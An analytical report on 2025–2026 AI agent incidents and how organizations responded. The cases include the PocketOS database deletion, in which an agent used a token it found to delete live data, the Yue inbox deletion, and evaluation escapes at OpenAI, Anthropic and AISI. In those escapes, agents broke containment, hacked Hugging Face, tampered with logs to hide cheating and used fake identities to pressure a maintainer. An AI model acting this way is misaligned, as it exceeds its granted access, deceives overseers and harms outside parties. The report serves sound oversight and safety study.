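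PocketOS, whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental companies, lost its live database in nine seconds on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with its login details, looked for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live data at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible but weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a convincing explanation whatever caused its action.

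Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, and says Railway didn't warn that it could also delete data and offered no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says this token covered Crane's whole account, but that narrower ones were available for a single project or even a single environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made an overly broad token the easiest one to create. Both accounts could be largely right. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but apparently not what it can do there. If Crane needed to manage the live service's addresses, even a token for that environment alone might have been able to delete its data.

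They also disagree about the backups. Crane understood from Railway's documentation that deleting a volume deletes its backups, and he restored a three-month-old copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate off-site copies, that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that PocketOS now has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery. Crane's post is therefore useful for learning what he knew that weekend, but not for judging the final loss. The rental companies still had customers arriving on Saturday for bookings that had vanished, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

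Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, carried them out at once. The forum post *PostgresSQL Volume lost* describes how another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API on April 13, before Crane's post. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and pointed to the documentation. Within days of Crane's post, as the story spread, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups. Unless the change was already under way, Railway seems to have been responding to the publicity, since the earlier loss had exposed the same weakness but drawn little attention.

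### A television season and a disputed cause

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on November 22. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to a server, according to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the show until 2027. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, confirmed that Mastiff must re-edit the season from the raw footage, but she blamed human error and a failed backup.

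Lindqvist said there was no agent that "acted independently", but an employee could still have given an agent a bad instruction. If an agent was involved, the public doesn't know what task Mastiff intended for it or which permissions it had. The public also doesn't know whether Mastiff has changed anything since. The failed backup is the best-established fact, and it would have made a mistaken deletion just as damaging if a person had done it.

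### OpenAI's isolated test environment

AI developers test how well a new model could attack computer systems by giving it hacking exercises with some of its safeguards switched off. They rely on the test environment to keep the model away from real targets. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that models in such tests had acted against real systems.

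OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, and the company considered their environment highly isolated, but the agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped through this service and broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets), obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

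The technical report also describes warnings that OpenAI's July announcement had not mentioned:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what this meant |
| June 27 | An alert showed agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
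| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the known route and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests, and the next day linked them to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, after testing had resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its data.

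The July 5 response was a reasonable technical fix, but it left the main assumption in place. Staff closed one route out, and agents found another the day after testing resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this well, since the responsible leaders did not understand the signs that one team had seen. Normalization of deviance fits less well, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone studied the agents' unauthorized messages and declared them acceptable. The June 27 decision comes closest, since staff had traced the scanning to the test and still let it run.

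OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment, restricted access to the model mainly responsible and tightened network controls. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 test continued by default, but under this rule it would stop by default if the system rated the alert as severe enough. Thiokol's engineers had no such rule on the eve of the *Challenger* launch and had to show that the cold was dangerous.

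OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so the result is stronger evidence that they would catch a repeat than that they would catch a different failure. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, and two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behavior.

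### Anthropic's fictional targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained access to three real organizations' systems in six of these runs. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the models had live internet access, although they had been told they had none. They mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In the worst incident, they obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

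Anthropic writes that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real. Assuming it is low-risk for that reason is much the same mistake as calling an IT help desk non-critical because its tickets are trivial.

Anthropic found the six runs, about one in 23,500, only because it went back through the records. The earliest were from April, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months, and before July the company could in good faith have counted all six as trouble-free. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't noticed either.

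Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on July 23 and later resumed them with added controls. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a new classifier for detecting problems in real time. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company also planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training.

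### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left its agents connected to the internet so they could download tools, but had isolated them from its other systems, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

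Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

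AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance. In the most serious case, a stranger who did not know about the test prevented harm. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had a less obvious warning on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its own incident, when it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It still left the connection open for the runs that began going wrong on July 25, possibly because cheating on a test didn't look like a danger to anyone outside the test.

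AISI's staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The institute is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test and auditing old tests for similar behavior. It is also checking that tasks have a legitimate solution, since faulty instructions had led some agents to infer that theirs had none. In September it published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

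### Relying on containment

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all switched off safeguards other than containment to measure what a model could do at its most dangerous, so they depended heavily on containment. If containment and the ordinary safeguards each failed independently in 1% of runs, both would fail in one run in 10,000. With the ordinary safeguards off, nothing would back up containment, which would fail in one run in 100. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and software that its customers use.

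An organization's explanation of an incident affects what it repairs. In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on August 31, also covers the British AISI incident. ITPro reports that the company now blamed both poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Including the AISI incident may explain part of the change. But a company that saw only a wrong network setting would probably have corrected it without changing the model's training.

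Anthropic also admits that it saw no warning of misconduct this severe in its pre-release checks. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

### Fixes, rules and habits

After an incident, an organization can change its technology, its rules or the way its people behave when nobody is checking. Outsiders can usually see only the first two:

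| Case | Technical fix | New rule | Sign of a change in habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate development and live databases | None known | None known |
| PocketOS and Railway | 48-hour delay before deletions, including backups | None known | None known at either company |
| Swedish television season | None known | None known | None known |
| OpenAI | Tighter isolation and more monitoring | Pause after a severe alert unless staff can show that it is false | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
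| Anthropic | Real-time detection and new pre-release tests | Stricter terms for outside testers | Searched 141,006 old runs without a known incident of its own |
| AISI | Network limits and live monitoring | Staff must justify internet access | Began auditing past tests |

The entries in the last column are weak evidence of lasting habits. OpenAI said in late August that holding back its training run had cost it a lot, and companies rarely accept such a cost only for show. But it did so under intense public attention, and the practice may not last once that attention fades. The 30-minute rule will have become a habit if responders still pause the work after dozens of false alarms. They may instead learn to dismiss alerts as false before the 30 minutes are up, much as people approve permission requests without reading them.

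OpenAI could measure this by recording how often a severe alert leads to a pause, how long the pause takes, and how often staff later find that an alert they dismissed was real. It could also send planted alerts at random times. AISI could count how many requests for internet access its managers reject, since requiring a justification changes little if managers accept every one.

In the two database cases, the known fixes came from suppliers. Crane's post lists five demands, all directed at suppliers, including narrower tokens and backups stored elsewhere. This focus is understandable, because one change at Railway protects all its customers, even those who never hear of PocketOS. The supplier fixes support the view that access and system design matter more than culture. But a delay before deletion doesn't protect a company that leaves a powerful token in a forgotten file if its agent copies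 data instead of deleting it. There is no public information on whether PocketOS now stores its tokens differently.

In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one Railway customer reported adding a separate backup after reading Crane's post about PocketOS, a small sign that the story changed someone's behavior. Another thought that people would be fine as long as they didn't leave a key in a random file "like this guy did".

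### What the public record leaves out

Most agent failures are less newsworthy than the database that vanished in nine seconds or the agent that deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, the user johanstivenrengifo wrote that an agent asked to analyze a connection error had instead deleted the database and its disk. Someone marked the thread as solved, with no public reply. An organization that notices a risky permission and removes it before it causes harm usually leaves even less of a public record.

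Public databases can only partly correct this, because they depend on someone reporting the event. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS deletion on its *Railway API* page, and in that case PocketOS's founder was willing to write about it at length. Such entries are useful for finding cases and studying their causes, but their number also rises when journalists pay more attention.

The disclosures of summer 2026 show how much incident reporting depends on whether people look for incidents. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had breached an outside company's systems during a test. Within days, another report described a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI leaving its test environment to look up answers. The cluster may reflect more capable models, but Anthropic's oldest incidents dated from April and came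 to light only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The jump in disclosures in July therefore partly reflects incidents that happened months earlier.

Security companies also publish counts of agent incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for securing AI, so the figure is best used to find individual cases that someone can check. Such counts also depend on definitions. The Swedish television season, for example, could be classed as an agent failure, a human error or both.

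Even a complete count of failures wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many deployments run without trouble. A count of 188 failures would mean a rate of about 1% across 20,000 deployments, but about one in 100,000 across 20 million. If people reported only one failure in 50, both true rates would be 50 times higher.

Anthropic and AISI are unusual in knowing how many runs they examined. Anthropic found six harmful runs in 141,006 and AISI found ten in 122, so their rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Anthropic was searching many kinds of test for unintended internet access, while AISI had given its agents open internet access and a very hard task. A company can't use either rate to predict how often its own ticket agent will misbehave.

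Organizations in the news are under pressure to announce changes, so these cases probably overstate how much a typical organization changes after a failure. They also leave out companies that fix their agents' permissions without telling anyone, which may have better safety cultures than the organizations in the news.

### Which failures organizations must report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the main AI laws in Europe and California cover much more serious events:

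| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Usually 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases |
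| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents, which the Act defines by the same harms | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

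The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the European duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the reporting duty for these systems will probably have little practical effect. Developers of the most capable models already have a reporting duty, but they will often not know what happened inside a customer's company.

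PocketOS probably did not have to report its incident under these rules. Booking software for car rentals is not a high-risk use, PocketOS does not develop frontier models, and nobody was hurt. The Replit deletion falls even further below the reporting threshold, as would almost anything the ticket agent could do. Unlike the aviation system, neither law has a general duty to report near misses.

The July incidents are closer to the reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that uses deception to undermine the developer's own controls or monitoring if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to bring out such behavior. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the evaluator. Its test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception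 might not apply, but lawyers could argue about whether the risk was great enough. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so outsiders may never learn whether a company filed one. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymized annual summaries.

Other laws can also cover small failures. The EU's data protection regulation generally gives an organization 72 hours to notify the authorities after it discovers that it has accidentally lost or disclosed personal data, unless the event is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the ticket agent sent one customer's payment history to another, the company might have to report it. But the regulation does not specifically require the company to say whether an agent or an employee sent the message, so the regulator may not be able to count the incident as an agent failure.

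## Whether loose controls reach important systems

In the last of the four links, loose controls on a minor system lead to trouble on an important one. Even an accurate count of agent failures would not show whether this had happened. It can happen in at least three ways. A supervisor who has approved the ticket agent's work for months may trust it as much once it pays refunds. The company may copy the ticket agent's permissions and approval settings to an agent that runs payroll. Or it may leave the agent as it is and connect the ticket system to billing, so that someone who breaks into the ticket system can also get into billing.

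Loose controls can reach important systems in different ways, and each needs its own evidence and remedy. Retraining a supervisor would not remove an agent's connection to billing. An engineer may also copy settings just to save an afternoon's work, without trusting the agent any more than before.

### From routine notices to security warnings

The experiments closest to the supervisor's situation concern pop-up messages. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who get used to harmless notifications also pay less attention to a security warning they have never seen.

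They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notice showed the participant's score, and the participant had to click to continue. At one point a fake browser message appeared instead, apparently triggered by an outside website. Some participants saw it after their first picture, before any score notices, while others had already dismissed 14 notices. The researchers used four messages, which resembled the score notice to different degrees. Converting their reported odds into percentages gives roughly these results:

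| Message | Resemblance to the score notice | Accepted with no earlier notices | Accepted after 14 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site wants to know your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| A site wants to install a browser add-on | Fairly close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet that contains macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |

Each percentage is based on only about 60 people. The increase for the location request is fairly convincing, the increase for the add-on is borderline, and the drop for the spreadsheet could easily be due to chance.

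Vance and colleagues showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning to check whether people were just tired. People dismissed the duck no faster after 14 notices than at the start, which is evidence against tiredness. But the researchers acknowledge that participants might have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. The four messages also asked for different things, so their appearance may not explain the whole pattern. People also responded faster to the program-file message after the notices. The researchers treat this as no change, although by their own figures chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time.

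A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), makes the basic finding more credible. In two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, habituation again carried over from notifications to warnings. This can happen even when people consciously know the difference between the two. The effect was weaker when warnings looked different or required a different response. An earlier study by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, found that people's attention to repeated warnings declined over a working week.

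If the ticket agent uses the same box and button to ask permission to move a ticket and to pay a refund, supervisors will probably approve more refunds without reading them. The company could instead make supervisors type the amount of each refund. But these experiments don't show that someone who is careless with tickets becomes careless with money. People were as unwilling to save a program file after 14 notices as before, which suggests that they can stay careful about a request that stands out.

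### Summer Yue's two inboxes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described how her confidence in an agent carried over from a low-stakes trial to a real system. She had spent weeks trying out OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, on what she called her "toy inbox". It worked well, so she gave it her real one. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed.

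The real inbox was much larger and filled the agent's working memory. OpenClaw compressed the conversation to make room, a step called compaction, and by Yue's account it lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox.

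Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she "got overconfident" because the agent had done well on the toy inbox. Her explanation fits the sequence of events, although people are not always right about why they made a mistake. By the rule of three, weeks of good results would have put an upper bound on the likely failure rate only for inboxes like the toy one, and the size of the real inbox caused the trouble.

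An agent with a good record can become unreliable on longer tasks, even without compaction. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that an agent that gets 95% of its individual steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps succeed or fail independently, such an agent completes five steps without a mistake about 77% of the time, but 20 steps only about 36% of the time.

Yue's control was also weak from the start, because the agent had permission to delete and only an instruction held it back. Read-only access would have protected the real inbox however confident she was. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had saved her rule to its memory and that "It won't happen again". A saved rule may survive compaction better than one given in conversation, but it doesn't remove the agent's permission to delete.

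This was personal use, so it isn't evidence of how Meta deploys agents at work. No colleague had to approve the move to the real inbox, whereas a company might have required approval. Still, Yue's job is to think about how AI systems go wrong, so expertise evidently doesn't prevent this mistake.

### The December outage at Amazon

Amazon is the best-known company where loose controls may have spread from a minor system to a major one. Amazon's account differs from press reports on several points, including how much AI contributed.

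In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour outage in a service that shows customers how much they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Employees also described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding tool. One senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

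Amazon replied in February that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to a job or account). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, because it wants to learn from incidents before their impact grows. People who favor starting with low-stakes mistakes hope companies will respond this way.

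Amazon and its employees describe much the same mechanism but disagree about what to call it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their users and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers in both incidents did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. If these accounts are right, an engineer had too much access and the agent inherited it.

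When an agent inherits access this way, permissions are copied from a person to an agent rather than from a pilot to a critical system. The company may have tolerated the engineer's extra access for years because engineers seldom delete a whole environment to fix a fault. Giving an agent the same access creates a new risk, even though nobody has changed the permissions themselves.

Amazon's statements about the earlier incident are hard to reconcile. It first told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the earlier incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". It then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier incident affected only an internal tool. But in its full statement to The Decoder, published in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing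 system*, AWS said it had added the safeguards "following these events", in the plural.

### Two outages in March

Amazon's retail website then had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The order-loss figures for two of them come from internal documents that journalists obtained.

| Date | What happened | Reported cost | Part played by AI |
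|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | AWS's cost-reporting service failed in one region | No customer inquiries, according to Amazon | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and Amazon blames a misconfigured role |
| March 2, 2026 | An incident on the retail site involved the Q tool | Nearly 120,000 orders | An engineer apparently followed an AI tool's bad advice |
| March 5, 2026 | The site and app failed for nearly six hours after a code change that had skipped the formal approval process | 6.3 million orders | None, by Amazon's account |

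On March 10 Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the outages. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note's list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg, citing the same newspaper, adds that someone removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. They may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting a mistake in a draft.

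Amazon then began a 90-day reset covering about 335 critical systems. According to CNBC, which Roytburg cites, Treadwell wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the store.

Amazon published a correction, noting that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims. Its main points were:

- Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools at all. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.
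- None of the incidents involved AI-written code.
- The incidents were "separate, unrelated operational issues".
- They affected only the retail store's infrastructure, and AWS was not involved.
- Amazon had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.
- Reviewing outages is a routine part of the weekly meeting.

Amazon also said that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. That is an important admission that a mistake could spread too far, whoever made it. The claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is less convincing. If an engineer acts on an AI tool's wrong answer, the tool is part of the cause, even if a better-designed system would have contained the damage.

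The dispute over approvals is partly about wording. Amazon could have introduced the reset, which tightens controls on every change to 335 systems, and still be right that it made no special rule for users of AI tools. But according to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, and outsiders can't settle the matter without Treadwell's note.

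### Spread or unrelated weaknesses

One argument that loose controls spread at Amazon is that in both the December and March 5 outages, an engineer changed a live system without an approval that was normally required. The first outage was small and the second was enormous. Amazon was urging its developers to use AI throughout this period, and employees told the Financial Times that the company wanted 80% of developers to use it for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. People in several divisions might have learned from this pressure that speed mattered more than procedure, as people at NASA did from pressure to launch.

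AI could also have strained the controls even if no one became careless. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Rogelberg that tools such as Q help engineers produce more code faster, which may disrupt how a company writes, checks and deploys code. Reviewers would then have more code to review in the same time.

The outages may have come from unrelated weaknesses. The December outage was at AWS, and the March ones were in the retail business, which has its own infrastructure and management. One outage involved excessive permissions, another involved bad advice, and the largest involved a skipped procedure. There is no public evidence that anyone copied a setting from one division to the other, or that the engineer behind the March 5 change had ever worked with Kiro.

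A shared weakness is also weaker evidence of a connection between incidents than it may seem. Suppose that missing approvals contribute to 30% of Amazon's serious incidents, for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if the six incidents (two at AWS and four on the retail site) were independent, there would be about a 58% chance that at least two involved a missing approval.

For the same reason, outsiders can learn little from AI's presence in an incident. If engineers use AI tools for half of all changes, about half of all incidents will involve AI even if the tools add no risk. By Amazon's count, AI played a part in only one of the recent incidents. A proper comparison would use incidents per thousand changes, with and without AI, on equally critical systems. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that Amazon stood by its claim to have seen no compelling evidence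 that incidents are more common with AI tools, but gave no data to check it against.

Job cuts are another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of layoffs, which included 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Amazon disputes this too. Having fewer staff could explain both a rushed change and a missing reviewer, even if agents played no part.

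The order losses are the strongest reason to be careful about blaming AI for the March incidents. The March 5 outage accounts for about 98% of the orders lost in the two incidents, and Amazon says AI had no part in it. On the public evidence, that outage better illustrates what can happen when someone skips an approval, though Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* presents the week as a reminder that even large organizations can stumble when they deploy AI.

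The record fits a third explanation at least as well, which is that caution failed to spread between divisions. AWS required peer review after its small outage in December, but less than three months later a retail engineer could still change a critical system without formal approval. The retail business may have had loose controls all along, rather than picking them up from AWS. A company that learns from a minor failure in one division gets only part of the benefit if the other divisions assume the lesson doesn't apply to them.

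### After the reset

If the 90-day reset began around the time of the March 10 meeting, it ended in early June. No known public account describes what it achieved or which of its rules Amazon kept. Even a sharp drop in outages wouldn't show what had caused the earlier ones, because slower, better-checked changes should help whether the cause was AI, layoffs or old habits. Four severe incidents in one week is unusual, so the following months would probably have been quieter even without the reset.

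Later news gives only indirect hints. In August, *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a failed AI coding project had cost Amazon $1.8 million and that nobody had noticed for nearly five months. This shows that parts of Amazon were still not watching their agents closely, but since the failure was in monitoring spending, it doesn't show that engineers were again changing the store without approval.

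*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo Amazon published in October, urges its software engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. It also calls measures such as AI adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that they could do harm if managers turn them into targets. This is a notable change of tone, since Amazon employees had described an 80% target. But the harms it names are higher costs and more complicated software. It also says the measures correlate well with the results Amazon wants, so a manager could reasonably read the memo as permission to keep tracking them.

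### Minor systems with important connections

Two security breaches show how a minor system can expose an important one even if nobody becomes more confident or copies anything. No AI agent did anything wrong in either breach.

Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that a hacking group, which the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading some of its executives' email. The group got in roughly as follows:

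1. In late November 2023 it tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts, making few attempts so as to avoid detection. It guessed the one for an old test account, which did not require a second form of identification.
2. From there it took over an old test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
3. It used that application to create others and gave them permission to read employees' mailboxes.
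4. It read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff until Microsoft noticed on January 12.

In March 2024 Microsoft added that the group had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code and internal systems. Microsoft also said that its current policy would require the second form of identification on a new test system of this kind. The old system had not been updated to meet that standard. The test account would have seemed non-critical judging by its task, but its connections gave it a path to the chief executives' correspondence and beyond. Least privilege would have removed that path, whatever the password was.

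The second breach involved Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of them had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. In 2025, attackers got into the code repositories of Salesloft, Drift's owner, and later into Drift's cloud systems, where they stole the tokens that let Drift connect to its customers' accounts. They used the tokens between August 8 and 18 to export data from those customers' Salesforce systems. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

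The attackers then searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in its stolen data, much of which was text from customer-support cases. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Support tickets can contain such keys because customers paste all sorts of things into them. The ticket agent could therefore read a key on its first day, even if its owner had given it no access to billing.

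Both breaches are well documented because attackers succeeded and the victims investigated. They show that an attacker can use a forgotten connection to get from a minor system to an important one, but not how often minor systems have such connections. They are also weak evidence about safety culture, because Microsoft staff may have neglected the test application out of carelessness or may not have known it existed.

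Agents could make such connections more common. A company that adds one tool a month to a successful agent may have twelve new paths by the end of the year.

### Evidence of spread inside one company

A company would need records that begin before its first pilot and cover both minor and critical systems to show that loose controls had spread. Finding the same failure in two places isn't enough, because both may have had the problem from the start.

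| Possible route | What would suggest spread | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence carries over | People who supervised a successful pilot check critical work less than they did before, and less than comparable colleagues | They check routine work less but critical work as carefully as ever |
| Someone copies settings | The payroll agent has permissions that only the ticket agent ever needed | Someone chose each permission afresh and wrote down why |
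| Someone adds a connection | A minor system gains a path to a critical one and nobody reviews its controls again | The connection triggers a new review before it goes live |

Copied settings should be the easiest to detect. Configuration files usually have a history, and an unused permission left over from another job is a good clue to where the file came from. To check connections, security staff could try to reach payroll from an ordinary test account every few months. If they succeed in June but failed in March, they can look for what changed.

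Carried-over confidence is harder to measure because people's attention leaves fewer traces. Suppose a company tracks how often engineers skip a required review on critical systems. Before the agent pilot, the teams due to join it and the remaining teams both skip 2% of reviews. A year later, the pilot teams skip 6% and the others 3%. That gap would suggest that confidence had carried over, and with 1,000 changes in each group, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if the changes were independent. But one careless team could account for most of it, and managers may have chosen the busiest teams for the pilot. The company could address the selection problem by choosing at random which teams get agents first.

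It should also plant a few test mistakes in critical work and compare how many each of the two groups catches, because a completed review doesn't show whether the reviewer was paying attention.

Amazon could answer part of the question from records it probably has. It could check when the December role gained its extra permissions and whether anyone reviewed them when Kiro was introduced. It could also count how often retail engineers bypassed formal approval in the years before they had agents. If they did so just as often in 2023, the March 5 change probably followed an old habit that this time affected an important system.
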